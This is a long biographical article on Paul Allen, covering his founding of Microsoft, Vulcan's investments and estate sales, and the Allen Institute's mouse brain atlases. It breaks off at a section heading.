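# Paul Allen: Microsoft, Vulcan and the funding of brain science and artificial intelligence

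## Learning to program and founding Microsoft, 1968–1983

Paul Gardner Allen (1953–2018) was an American programmer, investor and philanthropist who founded Microsoft with Bill Gates in 1975. He left the company in 1983, aged 30, but kept his shares, which later rose in value and paid for sports teams, research institutes and work on artificial intelligence.

### Paid in computer time

Allen grew up in Seattle, the son of a university librarian and a schoolteacher. When he was 12, his parents sent him to Lakeside, a private school. By 1968 Lakeside had a room with a teletype, a kind of electric typewriter, connected to a remote General Electric mainframe, according to *Allen, Paul (1953-2018)* in HistoryLink, an online encyclopedia of Washington State history. The Lakeside Mothers Club paid for this setup, which almost no other secondary school had. It used time-sharing, which lets many users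 work on one large computer at once, each through a terminal. Older systems ran jobs in batches and made the programmer wait, and Allen later thought he might not have had the patience for them as a teenager. Allen met Gates at Lakeside in the fall of 1968, when he was 15 and Gates was almost three years younger.

The boys soon got more computer time than a school could buy. A nearby firm, Computer Center Corporation, had leased a PDP-10, a mainframe made by Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), and needed people to find faults in its operating system, the program that manages the machine and lets other programs use it. According to the Allen estate's page *Microsoft*, the two got free, unlimited access in return for trying to crash the computer. They also searched the firm's garbage for printouts of the operating system's code. To read them, Allen spent weeks with the manuals learning assembly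 code, in which the programmer writes the processor's instructions one at a time. Microsoft's first product would later depend on this skill.

In November 1970 a time-sharing company in Portland hired them to write a payroll program, again in exchange for computer time rather than cash. Allen entered Washington State University in the fall of 1971 but repeatedly left to work with Gates. On his first leave he went to Vancouver, Washington, where the contractor TRW paid them $165 a week to work on its overdue software for managing the Bonneville Power Administration's grid. On his second, in 1974, he took a programming job at Honeywell in Massachusetts, close to Harvard, where Gates was a student. Allen never finished his degree.

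Their own company, Traf-O-Data, was meanwhile going badly. Its product was a small, single-purpose computer that turned the holes roadside traffic counters punched in paper tape into graphs. It used Intel's 8008, an early microprocessor (a whole processor on one chip). Their partner Paul Gilbert struggled with the hardware for eighteen months, because a delay of a microsecond in one signal froze the machine. In *How Paul Allen and Bill Gates landed on the idea for Microsoft*, an excerpt from his memoir *Source Code* (2025), Gates recalls a demonstration for county officials at his parents' house, where the tape reader broke and the officials left after finishing their coffee.

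This left Gates with a distaste for hardware, which shaped his discussions with Allen over long dinners around Boston in the fall of 1974. Allen proposed building a computer company on the model of DEC, or selling consumers a time-sharing service with news and perhaps recipes. He also suggested wiring cheap chips together into a machine that would undercut IBM. Gates studied that idea and concluded that they could match an IBM System/360, which could cost several hundred thousand dollars, for about $20,000. He still didn't want to do it, because they would have needed parts, assembly workers and floor space, while software needed only the two of them and a computer.

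Allen's memoir, *Idea Man* (2011), describes the same dinners from his side. "Each time I brought an idea to Bill, he would pop my balloon," he wrote. Forrest Mims, who co-founded MITS, the company that made the Altair computer, quotes the line in *Startups*. Financial Times journalist Richard Waters reviewed the memoir in the Los Angeles Times (*Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen settles some old scores in memoir*). He thought it rather convenient that the book cast Allen as the visionary and Gates as the strategist who could not see what microprocessors would do.

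The two memoirs conflict less than their reputations suggest. Allen saw early that cheap processors would put computers in ordinary people's hands, and most of his proposals involved building machines. Gates kept steering their discussions back to software. Neither idea was much use without the other. Gates has freely credited Allen with the first. *'This Is Happening Without Us!'* (Fleishman, 2018) reports that in a tribute published the day after Allen's death, Gates said Allen had understood the coming change far earlier than he did. Gates has been less consistent about who first saw the importance of software. In an interview with Isaacson in *Dawn of a revolution*, he said "we" had the insight that a software industry could exist, and elsewhere he called it the most important idea "I" ever had.

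### Writing BASIC without an Altair

In December 1974 Allen saw the new issue of Popular Electronics at a newsstand in Harvard Square. The cover showed the Altair 8800, a computer built around Intel's new 8080 chip and sold to hobbyists as a kit for $439. Isaacson and Mims write that Allen bought the magazine and hurried with it to Gates's room, while Gates remembered Allen fetching him and taking him to the newsstand. In all three accounts, Allen's message was that what they had been talking about was happening without them.

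The Altair had no high-level language, so its owner had to program it in something close to the chip's own instructions. Allen and Gates proposed to supply a BASIC interpreter, a program that reads instructions in the simple language BASIC and carries them out one by one. They wrote to MITS, in Albuquerque, claiming to have one already, and telephoned when they got no reply. They had not yet written any of the code. Gates did the talking but gave his name as Paul Allen, since Allen looked older and would make the trip to Albuquerque. Ed Roberts, the head of MITS, told them that the first person to turn up with a working BASIC would get the contract.

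They also had no Altair. Harvard's Aiken laboratory had a PDP-10, but it used a different set of instructions and could not run code meant for an 8080. Allen bought the chip's manual and wrote a simulator, a program that let the PDP-10 carry out 8080 instructions as the chip would. He also needed a way to produce 8080 code on the PDP-10. Farquhar, a computer security specialist who writes about early machines, explains that Allen did this with a set of macros for the PDP-10's assembler, the program that turns assembly code into the numbers a processor executes. Within weeks they could write, test and correct Altair programs at Harvard.

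Gates wrote the core of the interpreter, first on yellow legal pads and then at a terminal. Neither he nor Allen wanted to write the floating-point routines, which handle very large and very small numbers. At dinner, a student named Monte Davidoff mentioned that he had written such routines, and they hired him for $400.

An Altair with extra memory installed would have 4K, enough for about four thousand characters, and the interpreter had to fit in that with room left for the user's own program. The three competed to write each subroutine in the fewest instructions. Isaacson reports that by late February 1975, after eight weeks, they had the interpreter down to 3.2K.

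If Allen had misunderstood one instruction in the manual, the simulator would have contained the same mistake, and the interpreter could have passed every test at Harvard but failed on the real chip. The Register's *Microsoft cofounder Allen unloads on Gates* says that Gates stayed up the night before the presentation to check Allen's code once more.

They had both overlooked the need for a loader. An Altair started with nothing in memory, so someone had to enter by hand a short program that told it how to read a paper tape. Allen realized this as his plane was approaching Albuquerque, and he wrote the loader on a steno pad before landing. It had never been run, even in the simulator. At MITS he entered it with the switches on the front panel and waited ten minutes while the machine read the tape. The teletype then printed a question about memory size. Allen typed 7168, then an instruction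 to print the sum of 2 and 2, which would test Davidoff's arithmetic as well as Gates's interpreter. The teletype printed 4. Roberts agreed to license the program.

Altair BASIC was an interpreter, which let people write and run programs in one language. Allen's estate wrongly says that the Altair needed "an operating system", though the same page correctly calls the product an interpreter a few lines later. Microsoft first supplied IBM with an operating system in 1981, and did not write it from scratch.

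Allen's share of BASIC depends on whether one counts the simulator and macros he wrote. By Allen's own estimate, as Farquhar relays it, Gates wrote about 45% of the code and Allen about 20%, excluding those tools. Farquhar compares this to two people writing a novel when one of them also had to write the word processor. The comparison seems fair, because there was a waiting list for Altairs, and without the simulator the two could have written code by hand for months with no way to test it.

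Auditors noticed that Gates, then a Harvard sophomore, was using most of the time on a computer that the Defense Department paid for. The university admonished him for letting Allen, who was not a student, log on with his password.

Roberts hired Allen to run software at MITS, and on April 4, 1975 Allen and Gates formed the partnership they first called Micro-Soft. Eddie Currie, Allen's manager at MITS, recalls in Edge's *Paul Allen Remembered* that Allen spent his days extending BASIC for MITS, in versions for 4K, 8K and 12K of memory, and his evenings adapting it for other manufacturers, with breaks to play guitar. Money came in slowly because Altair owners copied the tapes and Microsoft and MITS disputed the license. By Allen's account, MITS withheld payments during nine months of arbitration, which nearly put Microsoft out of business. The arbitrator ruled for Microsoft, which then sold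 BASIC to almost every maker of small computers, at $250,000 for a fully paid source license. The partners moved the business to Bellevue, near Seattle, in January 1979.

### An operating system for IBM

In 1980, IBM secretly approached Microsoft for programming languages for its own personal computer. By the end of the talks, Microsoft had also promised an operating system for the machine's 16-bit processor, although Microsoft did not have one.

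Allen was already negotiating to license QDOS, short for Quick and Dirty Operating System, which had been written by Tim Paterson, a programmer at a small local company called Seattle Computer Products. Gates later recalled about 48 hours when he and Steve Ballmer, a Harvard friend who had joined to help run the business, had formally offered QDOS to IBM but Microsoft still had no rights to it. Meanwhile, he said, he was giving Allen "a really hard time".

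In *Idea Man*, Allen writes that Gates argued against supplying an operating system at all, a claim that Los Angeles Times reviewer Waters notes with some suspicion. In most accounts, Kazuhiko Nishi, Microsoft's partner in Japan, was the strongest advocate of supplying one. No one disputes Allen's part in the purchase of the operating system.

Microsoft paid a total of $75,000 for Paterson's system. The price usually given, $50,000, was only the second payment. Paterson had kept improving the system, which his employer renamed 86-DOS, as *The IBM PC Part 3* (2012) recounts. Around the start of 1981, Microsoft took a non-exclusive license, paying $10,000 on signing and owing $15,000 more for each company it passed the system on to. According to *A Short History of MS-DOS*, which the magazine BYTE published in 1983, Microsoft had exactly one such customer at the time. That makes $25,000, the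 figure that CBS News' *DOS at 30* gives for the first payment. In July 1981, a couple of weeks before IBM launched its computer, Microsoft bought the system outright for another $50,000.

Under the first contract, Microsoft would have paid Seattle Computer Products $15,000 for each new manufacturer, so buying the system outright was cheaper from the fourth manufacturer on. More important, Microsoft now owned the system and could license it to anyone, including companies that built copies of IBM's machine. Allen wrote that he knew the purchase was a coup but could not claim to have known how valuable it would be.

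### The division of the company, and Allen's departure

Allen had assumed from the start that he and Gates were equal partners. When they formalized the partnership in 1975, Gates proposed a 60–40 split in his own favor, arguing that Allen drew a salary from MITS while Gates had done "almost everything on BASIC" without one. Allen was taken aback, but thought it over and accepted. Gates later asked for 64–36, and Allen accepted that too.

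Allen then asked Gates for more stock in recognition of his work on the SoftCard. This add-on board let an Apple II run software written for CP/M, at the time a leading operating system for small computers. Gates refused, and Allen wrote that "in that moment, something died for me."

In September 1982 doctors told Allen he had early, treatable Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. He worked less during radiation treatment. By his account, one evening in late December he stopped outside Gates's office and heard Gates and Ballmer complaining about his low output and discussing how to dilute his share by issuing options to themselves and other shareholders. He burst in, shouted at them and drove home. *Paul Allen's memoir, 'Idea Man,' shows Bill Gates in a mixed light* (Kellogg, 2011) reports that a reconciliation of sorts followed and that the memoir includes an apologetic note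 from Gates. By then Allen had decided to leave, and he resigned on February 18, 1983.

The only detailed account comes from Allen, the injured party, 28 years later, so its reliability is open to question. The Register noted that Allen had placed himself in early meetings that other people say he did not attend. But Farquhar points out that the technology columnist Robert X. Cringely had published a similar version about six years before the memoir, and Mims found that Allen's descriptions of shouting matches closely matched what Roberts and others at MITS had told him. Mims's evidence concerns Gates's temper, not the talk of dilution. The apologetic note is probably the best support for the story, because it suggests that Gates thought he had something to apologize for.

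Gates has never given a rival version of that evening, and his memoir, *Source Code*, ends before 1982. When Vanity Fair printed an excerpt from Allen's book in March 2011, Gates replied in writing that "my recollection of many of these events may differ from Paul's" and that he valued Allen's friendship and contributions. Daily Maverick reported that he declined to comment on the book itself, so HistoryLink is right only in a narrow sense that there is no record of him commenting on it publicly. Allen's estate maintains that the two men stayed friends until Allen's death, but Allen wrote in an epilogue to the 2012 paperback of his memoir that the book had caused a rupture.

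Allen stayed on Microsoft's board of directors after he resigned. His estate lists two terms, from June 1981 to April 1985 and from May 1990 to November 2000, while some biographies say he served continuously until 2000. The estate's dates are more believable because they are exact to the month, the estate has no motive to shorten his service, and the gap begins in the year he founded his own software company, Asymetrix.

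When Allen left, Gates offered to buy his stock for $5 a share. Allen wanted $10, Gates refused, and Allen kept all his shares. Microsoft sold shares to the public at $21 in March 1986, which would be a fourfold increase over Gates's offer if the company did not split or consolidate its shares in the three years between. Ownership percentages are safer to compare because a split doesn't change them.

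Uttal (1986) wrote in *Inside The Deal That Made Bill Gates $350,000,000* that Gates kept 45% of the company after the offering, a stake worth $350 million. Allen held roughly 25%. If Uttal valued Gates's stake at $31.25 a share, the price he quotes for that summer, then Microsoft had about 25 million shares and Allen held about 6.2 million of them, worth about $194 million.

| Share price in 1986 | Whole company | Gates (45%) | Allen (25%) |
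|---|---|---|---|
| $21.00, offering price | $520 million | $235 million | $130 million |
| $27.75, close on the first day | $690 million | $310 million | $175 million |
| $31.25, that summer | $780 million | $350 million | $195 million |
| $35.50, highest price by then | $880 million | $400 million | $220 million |

All of Microsoft was worth less than a billion dollars at the offering, so the common claim that the offering made Allen a billionaire cannot be right. A 1986 Seattle Post-Intelligencer story that Poynter (2015) quotes accurately called the founders "instant millionaires" and reported that Allen had gone to work at Asymetrix as usual.

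By 1986, giving way twice in the earlier bargaining had cost Allen about a tenth of the company, or some $75 million at that summer's price. The founders together held about 70% of Microsoft. An equal partnership would have given Allen 35%, and the 60–40 split 28%. He held 25%, as the 64–36 split implied. Employees and investors had therefore diluted both founders in the same proportion, and there is no sign that Gates and Ballmer diluted Allen alone, whatever they were planning in December 1982.

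Allen's stake reached a billion dollars when Microsoft's 1986 shares climbed to about $160. The shares rose under Gates's management, while Allen was busy with other things. Allen had founded Vulcan Inc. with his sister Jody in 1986 to manage his money.

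## Vulcan Inc. and what became of the fortune

Vulcan was a family office, a private company that manages one rich family's affairs. It held Allen's investments and property, and its staff administered his foundation. Jody Allen was its chief executive from 1986 until about 2015. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Minding Paul Allen*, a review of his memoir, notes that she ran both the investment firm and the foundation.

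*A Visionary In Search of a Vision* (Helm, 1995) describes Allen with a staff of about 40 in a plain office building in Bellevue. Pitches went first to William Savoy, who ran the investment arm, Vulcan Ventures. Savoy passed the most interesting ones to Allen, who judged them against his own picture of where technology was going. Savoy then bought into several companies in the same field, hoping that at least one would succeed. Another manager, Vern Raburn, supervised the companies. Allen liked to call their presidents with ideas but rarely brought up profit. When David Geffen offered him a share of the new film studio DreamWorks, Allen had bankers study the numbers, then agreed to pay nearly $500 million for 18% without quibbling over the price.

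Most of the money came from Microsoft shares, which made up about $4 billion of Allen's $4.8 billion in assets in 1995. By June 1999 he was worth more than $30 billion, including $22 billion in Microsoft shares, according to *Paul Allen's Wide Wild Wired World* (Corrigan, 1999). Five years later, Om.co's *How much is Paul Allen worth?* put his Microsoft stake at about $5 billion, out of a fortune of some $21 billion.

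Vulcan was therefore largely a means of turning Allen's Microsoft shares into other assets, and in hindsight selling the shares cost him more than any bad purchase. He held 57 million in 1995, which four later two-for-one splits would have turned into 912 million. At about $108 each, the price when he died in October 2018, they would have been worth some $98 billion. Forbes put his actual fortune at $20.3 billion. He had spent and given away a good deal by then, and few advisers would have told him to keep everything in one company.

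### The wired world

Allen expected a "wired world" in which fast networks would connect people's homes, and computing, telephone calls, television and shopping would merge on them. In 1995 he described to Helm a basketball fan who would call up a player's statistics during a game, switch camera angles, then order a ticket and a T-shirt from the same screen. That was a good forecast, and he had made others before it. *Forward-thinking Investments*, a page on his estate's website, quotes a 1977 interview in which he suggested that computers might bring grocery deliveries and let programmers work from home. According to the same page, he invested in over a hundred internet, media or communications companies and expected only some of them to succeed.

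Four of these bets show how the forecast fared as a guide to investing.

| Investment | Money in | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| AOL, 1992–1994 | $30 million at the start | A profit of $70 million |
| Ticketmaster, from 1993 | About $300 million for 80% | Shares worth $641 million in June 1999 |
| Starwave, 1992–1998 | Unclear | $350 million from Disney |
| Charter, from 1998 | About $8 billion | About $375 million in the bankruptcy, and a small stake |

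Allen acquired a quarter of AOL, which sold dial-up access to online services. He wanted more influence than a minority shareholder could have, and Helm reports that he sold his stake in 1994 because AOL would not let him buy more. At the peak of the dot-com boom, the stake would have been worth about $10 billion.

Allen controlled Ticketmaster, but HistoryLink says that its leadership resisted his plan to move the ticket seller quickly onto the internet. Accounts of what he paid range from $240 million to more than $325 million. HistoryLink says he sold out in 1997 for double his money, but he took shares in the buyer, which became USA Networks, and still held them two years later. Corrigan thought the return good but "not breathtaking" for a decade when most shares soared. Allen also founded Starwave to produce online content. It built ESPN's sports website, and Disney bought the company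 for that work.

These companies supplied services, but Allen also wanted to own the wires. In the early 1990s, cable operators were still years from carrying fast two-way traffic. Allen began buying cable operators in 1997 and paid $4.5 billion for Charter Communications, based in St. Louis, in 1998. AT&T and others were also bidding for cable systems, which pushed up prices. By June 1999, Corrigan calculated, Allen had spent $19 billion in cash and assumed debt to make Charter the fourth-largest cable operator in the country, with 5.5 million subscribers. That was roughly $3,450 per subscriber.

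After the technology bubble burst, some of Allen's technology and media holdings lost as much as 90% of their value, and he wrote off many small internet stakes entirely, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted on the blog pbokelly (2004). He dismissed dozens of employees, including Savoy, and moved Vulcan toward safer investments. He kept Charter, where he held 91% of the votes, according to a Charter Communications filing.

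Charter filed for bankruptcy in March 2009. In his *Opinion on Confirmation of Plan of Reorganization*, Judge James Peck of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York described it as a sound business with almost $22 billion of debt. The plan he approved canceled the existing shares, which wiped out Allen's $8 billion investment, but it also paid Allen about $375 million because Charter needed his cooperation. Charter wanted to keep the loans it had obtained from its senior lenders on good terms before the financial crisis, and those lenders could declare a default if Allen's voting power fell below 35%. Charter therefore needed him to keep his votes. His cooperation also preserved valuable tax losses, and Charter expected to gain billions from the arrangement.

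Allen ended up with 2% of Charter's equity, 35% of the votes and the right to choose four of its eleven directors, St. Louis Public Radio reported. He later gave up the extra votes and the board appointments, according to Next TV's *Allen Steps Back From Charter Control*.

Estimates of Allen's loss range from $7 billion to his own figure of $8 billion, partly because they count different things. The court's $8 billion was the money he put into Charter. His loss on Charter was $7.6 billion after subtracting the settlement, or $7.1 billion if his remaining stake, worth $535 million in 2012, is also subtracted. Allen's figure covered all his cable investments. It may be a little low, since Om.co put his loss on RCN, another cable company, at nearly $1.6 billion.

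Allen was right that cable would carry the wired world. Charter recovered, and in 2016 it bought Time Warner Cable and became the second-largest cable company in the United States. But Allen had paid boom prices and let the company borrow too much. Charter could refinance its debts in normal times, though hardly anyone could after Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. The timing was bad luck, but a company with less debt might have survived without wiping out its shareholders.

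The Spokesman-Review's *Paul Allen’s empire* reports Allen's defense that anyone investing on his scale during the boom should expect some failures. That reasoning applies to many small investments, but it doesn't excuse putting $8 billion into one company.

### Interval Research and its patents

In 1992 Allen offered David Liddle, a veteran of Xerox's PARC laboratory, $100 million to staff and run a research laboratory in Silicon Valley. Liddle hired programmers, writers, musicians and anthropologists to study whatever interested them and might prove useful in the next "interval", or generation, of technology. In 1995 Liddle told Helm that he was closer to commercial products than he had expected, and mentioned a line of wearable devices based on one of Allen's ideas. Raburn hoped the laboratory might produce another Microsoft.

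Allen closed Interval Research in 2000. His estate credits it with seven start-ups, about 300 patents and precursors of the QR code and the iPad. The claim about precursors is hard to assess because many laboratories had early versions of similar technologies.

In August 2010 Allen's company Interval Licensing sued eleven companies over four of the patents. The defendants were Apple, Google, YouTube, Facebook, Yahoo, eBay, Netflix, three office-supply chains and AOL, of which Allen had once owned a quarter. Interval did not sue Microsoft. A federal judge in Seattle dismissed the first complaint that December because it did not identify the allegedly infringing products, and Interval filed a more detailed one.

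Two of the patents covered ways of showing information, such as news, on parts of a screen that the user was not using. Many of their claims required the display to be "unobtrusive". In *Interval Licensing v. AOL* (2014), the federal appeals court for patent cases ruled those claims invalid because what distracts one person may not distract another, which left the claims' limits unclear. In July 2018, three months before Allen died, the same court ruled the remaining disputed claims invalid because they covered an abstract idea, which cannot be patented under US law.

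The suit damaged his reputation as an inventor. Google complained of people competing in the courtroom instead of the marketplace, and many commentators called Allen a patent troll, someone who makes money from patents by suing rather than making products. The label is a bit unfair, since trolls usually buy their patents and Allen had paid researchers for years to invent. But by 2010 the laboratory had been closed for a decade, and the defendants had built their businesses without it.

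### Rockets, land and teams

Allen spent $20 million on SpaceShipOne, his most successful technical project after Microsoft and one of his cheaper ones. The engineer Burt Rutan designed the small rocket plane to carry a pilot to the edge of space. He and Allen were competing for the Ansari X Prize, which offered $10 million to the first private team to send a crewed craft into space twice within two weeks. SpaceShipOne made its first qualifying flight on September 29, 2004, and won the prize with its second on October 4, when it reached 367,442 feet (112 kilometers). HistoryLink mistakenly gives the date of the first flight as the date of the win. Richard Branson's Virgin Group then took up the technology for space tourism.

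Stratolaunch, which Allen announced in 2011, was far more ambitious. He wanted an aircraft with two fuselages and six engines to carry a rocket to high altitude and release it to continue into orbit, which would avoid waiting for launch pads or good weather. The plane, which had the longest wingspan of any aircraft ever flown, first flew on April 13, 2019, six months after Allen's death, and stayed up for two and a half hours. It has never launched a rocket to orbit. Cerberus, a private equity firm, bought Stratolaunch later in 2019 and began using the plane to test hypersonic vehicles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound.

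Some of Allen's best investments had little to do with predicting technology. In the 1990s he lent $20 million to a group buying land for a park in South Lake Union, then a run-down district near downtown Seattle. Voters rejected the park, and Allen ended up with 11.5 acres. He kept buying until Vulcan owned as much as 60 acres there. In 2012 Vulcan sold Amazon an office complex for $1.16 billion. NAIOP, a trade association for commercial property, credits Vulcan Real Estate with more than $6.7 billion of projects in all. Allen also bought two sports teams. He bought the Portland Trail Blazers basketball team for $70 million in 1988 because he loved the game. In 1997 he bought the Seattle Seahawks football team, for $194 million according to Fortune (2026), to keep it from leaving the city.

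### Selling the estate

Jody Allen became executor and trustee when her brother died, which made her responsible for winding up nearly everything described above. Vulcan's investment group became a separate firm, Cercano Management, in 2021. GeekWire estimated its assets at $10 billion, while Consol's *Family office of Microsoft co-founder spins out $8b asset manager* gave a figure of $8 billion. Cercano still managed the estate's money after the split. The rest of Vulcan is now called Vale Group and provides services to the estate, according to *Vulcan*, a company profile on the recruiting site Handshake.

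In November 2022 Christie's auctioned Allen's art collection in New York for more than $1.5 billion, the largest total for any art auction. A painting by Seurat sold for $149 million. The proceeds went to charity, but the estate did not name the recipients.

The estate has continued to sell smaller assets. The museum where visitors could use Allen's restored vintage computers closed during the pandemic and never reopened, and Christie's auctioned the machines. In December 2025 the estate sold the site for $7.3 million, the same amount Allen's companies had paid for it, according to the Daily Journal of Commerce's *Vulcan sells SoDo site for over $7M* (2025).

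Allen's estate agreed in September 2025 to sell the Trail Blazers to a group led by Tom Dundon, who owns the Carolina Hurricanes hockey team. The NBA's governors unanimously approved the $4.25 billion deal on March 30, 2026, according to *NBA Approves $4.25 Billion Sale of Portland Trail Blazers to Tom Dundon* (Brooks, 2026). The sale appears to have closed, although the closing is less well documented than the approval.

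Allen's estate put the Seahawks up for sale in February 2026, ten days after the team won the Super Bowl, and in July agreed to sell it to the family of the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla. The league's owners approved the deal on August 26, and it closed on September 3, as the team and 740 The FAN's *Seahawks officially complete sale to Khosla family* (2026) reported. The estate did not disclose the terms when it announced the agreement. Fortune (2026) carried an Associated Press report in which an unnamed person put the price at $9.612 billion, a league record.

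At those prices, the Trail Blazers rose in value by about 11% a year and the Seahawks by about 14%, not counting the costs of running the teams and building their arenas. The two sales total nearly $13.9 billion, well over one and a half times what Allen put into Charter.

All of this is supposed to go to charity. The NFL website's *Super Bowl champion Seahawks announce franchise has begun formal sale process* quotes the estate as saying that Allen directed it to sell his sports holdings eventually and give "all Estate proceeds to philanthropy". The team's closing announcement, *Sale Of Seahawks To Khosla Family Is Complete* (2026), repeats the directive without naming a recipient, an amount or a date. The estate gave $3.1 billion to launch the Fund for Science and Technology in 2025, before either team changed hands, so the gift does not show where the sports money will go.

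## The brain institute and his other science funding

In September 2003 Allen committed $100 million to start the Allen Institute for Brain Science, a Seattle nonprofit. Its first project was to map where each gene is active in the mouse brain.

### Why he chose the brain

Allen usually explained his interest in the brain from a programmer's point of view. He told Time (2006) that people from computer science always find the brain fascinating, and that "we know so little about it". In Shaw's *The Passionate Research-Driven Philanthropy of Paul Allen*, Arthur Toga, a UCLA neurology professor who advised Allen, compares the brain to an operating system because both have to make decisions efficiently. Toga thought this similarity attracted Allen to the subject.

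Allen's mother had Alzheimer's, but Toga also praised him for doing all this without a personal motive, such as a relative with a brain disease. Toga may not have known about her illness, or may have been discreet. By 2012 Allen was publicly giving both scientific and personal reasons. *Paul Allen’s Big Bet to ‘Uncover the Essence of What Makes Us Human’* (Timmerman, 2012) quotes him as saying that the brain works in a "completely different and unknown fashion" from computers, and that he wanted to see cures because of his mother.

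Curiosity led Allen to start planning the institute before his mother's illness was diagnosed, though some accounts say her illness led to it within a few months. He gathered 21 scientists on his yacht in 2002 to discuss the project, and her diagnosis came in 2003, according to Philanthropy Roundtable, which draws on his memoir. The Allen Institute's *Paul G. Allen Commits $100 Million to Brain Research* (2003) reports that two years of planning preceded the announcement that September. Her illness may help explain why he kept funding the institute.

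According to the Allen Institute (2006), Allen asked the scientists what one thing would make the biggest difference to brain research. He later wrote in The Economist, in a passage reprinted in Open Access News' *Paul Allen on the Allen Brain Atlas* (2008), that the field needed a database of where genes are switched on in the mouse brain, a bigger job than any single laboratory could afford. The idea may be older than the yacht meeting. In Xconomy's *Allan Jones, the Force Behind Paul Allen’s Vision for Brain Science* (2012), Stephen Friend, who ran the biotech company Rosetta, says he himself pitched an open brain map to Allen and introduced him to James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, to help make the case.

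### One building and one task

Allen first planned to fund a consortium of university brain centers around the country. Allan Jones, who joined the project in April 2003 and later ran the institute, told Xconomy that Allen dropped this plan about a month after Jones joined. Allen thought it would be too hard to combine work from many sites, and he wanted a building in Seattle. After giving Interval Research a free hand, with disappointing results, he asked the institute for goals with deadlines and was willing to close programs that missed them.

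A university laboratory is usually one professor with a few students and junior researchers. The professor forms a hypothesis, applies for a grant to test it and collects the data the test requires. The junior members need papers under their own names to get their next job, so few would spend three years repeating one procedure for thousands of genes. The institute hired salaried staff to do that work and to gather the data before anyone had a hypothesis about it. *Of Mice and Men* (2022) describes cell biologists, engineers, programmers and data analysts working together there toward a common goal. Jones and Christof Koch, the institute's chief scientist, defended this model in the journal Neuron in 2016, writing that a gifted professor working in isolation with a student and a postdoc "will not tame the vast beast that is the genome and the brain", as GeekWire reported.

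The institute considered charging for its database but made it free to everyone, without registration. Allen joked that the terms of use were about a tenth as long as those for iTunes, according to GeekWire's *Paul Allen*. He insisted that the institute release data before its own scientists published papers on them. Most researchers withheld their data until they had published, for fear that a rival would publish first.

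In March 2012 Allen committed another $300 million, which the Allen Institute used to expand. That brought his total to about $500 million, so he must have given roughly $100 million more between the two announcements.

### The first mouse atlas

Nearly every cell in a mouse carries the same genes, but each cell uses only some of them. When a gene is active, or "expressed", the cell copies it into messenger RNA, which usually carries instructions for making a protein. The location of a gene's messenger RNA therefore shows where the gene is active. The institute set out to locate the messenger RNA of almost every mouse gene, one gene at a time.

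Lein, Hawrylycz and colleagues explained the method in *Genome-wide atlas of gene expression in the adult mouse brain*, published in Nature in January 2007. They used 56-day-old male mice of a single inbred strain and collected every brain between three and six hours after the lights came on. The mice were so alike that slices from many of them could go into one map. The staff cut each frozen brain into slices 25 micrometers thick, thinner than a human hair. For each gene they used every eighth slice, or one every 200 micrometers, across half the brain.

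They then stained the slices using in situ hybridization. For each gene, they made a strand of RNA that pairs with that gene's messenger RNA and attached a chemical tag to it. The strand stuck to matching RNA in the slice, and a further reaction left a colored deposit at each tag, marking the cells that were using the gene. An automated system photographed the slides.

Software fitted each set of photographs to a three-dimensional reference brain, first by moving the whole set into position and then by stretching parts of it to match. It also counted the stained cells and measured how strongly they had stained. Once every gene's pattern was on the same coordinates, researchers could look up which genes were active at a given spot in the brain, or search for genes with patterns similar to that of a given gene.

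The finished atlas covered more than 20,000 genes. It took 80 researchers, 250,000 slides and 85 million photographs and cost $41 million, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Microsoft Co-Founder Unveils ‘Brain Atlas’* (2006). The institute had announced a five-year project. The first data, on 2,000 genes, were due in early 2004 and came out that December, but the staff finished the atlas in September 2006, about two years early.

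The atlas shows where genes are active in the brain, not which neurons connect to each other. Some press accounts, including Xconomy's otherwise careful profile of Jones, wrongly call it a map of the brain's wiring. The institute later made a separate connectivity atlas, and *Global analysis of gene expression and projection target correlations* combines the two.

Lein and colleagues found that about 80% of the genes were active somewhere in the brain, while earlier work had suggested 60 to 70%. The earlier methods measured large pieces of tissue at once, so they tended to miss genes that were active in only a few cells. About 70% of the genes were active in fewer than a fifth of the brain's cells.

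The atlas also revealed divisions that anatomists had not seen under the microscope. In the hippocampus, which some kinds of learning and memory depend on, 1,137 of the 5,099 genes analyzed varied in activity from one part to another. The activity of one gene, Rasgrf1, marked out a large, sharp-edged area of the cerebellum that no one had recognized before. But very few genes were active in only one brain region, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to aim a drug at a single region.

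Scientists started using the atlas before it was complete. Ben Barres, a Stanford neurobiologist, said in the institute's own press release that it had saved his laboratory years of work, perhaps decades. Greg Foltz, a Seattle neurosurgeon, told Time that a list of the genes in a patient's brain tumor was like a phone book with only names. He used the atlas to see what those genes did in a healthy brain and which mattered to the tumor. Other researchers used it to study genes linked to autism, as in *Co-expression Profiling of Autism Genes in the Mouse Brain*.

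The standard procedures that made the atlas possible also caused some of its errors. The automated search for genes typical of one region missed several well-known ones, including Agrp in the hypothalamus. In *Gene expression mapped across mouse brain*, Sacha Nelson, a Brandeis neuroscientist who had no part in the project, told Phillips that catching them would have meant adjusting every experiment individually, which the institute wanted to avoid. Carrolee Barlow, who was also not involved, advised researchers to use the atlas as a guide and check it by experiment. Lein and colleagues themselves called it an incomplete snapshot, because gene activity changes with the time of day and RNA does not show how much protein a cell makes.

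### From genes to cell types and wiring

The institute later mapped gene activity in the mouse spinal cord and the human brain. The money Allen gave in 2012 paid for a more ambitious ten-year plan, which included recording the activity of thousands of neurons and taking a census of the brain's cell types. By October 2018, days before Allen died, the institute had released recordings from nearly 30,000 cells in the mouse visual cortex, according to BrightFocus, a foundation that funds research on brain and eye diseases.

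In December 2023 the institute and its partners published a cell-type atlas of the whole mouse brain. They measured gene activity in about four million cells and sorted the cells into some 5,300 clusters with similar patterns. The new method read thousands of genes in each cell, whereas the 2006 atlas had shown which cells used a gene, one gene at a time. Researchers do not yet know how many of the clusters do different jobs in the brain.

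In April 2025 the institute helped produce a map of the connections between individual neurons in a cubic millimeter of mouse visual cortex. The sample was about the size of a grain of sand, and a whole mouse brain is several hundred times larger. The project, called MICrONS, had US government funding and three main partners. Scientists at Baylor College of Medicine recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while a mouse watched videos. The Allen Institute then cut the same piece of brain into more than 25,000 slices and photographed them with electron microscopes, and a team at Princeton used AI to trace the cells from slice to slice. The reconstruction contains more than 200,000 cells and about 523 million synapses, the contacts through which neurons signal. Because the recordings and the wiring come from the same animal, researchers can compare what a neuron responds to with what it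 is connected to.

### Objections to collecting data first

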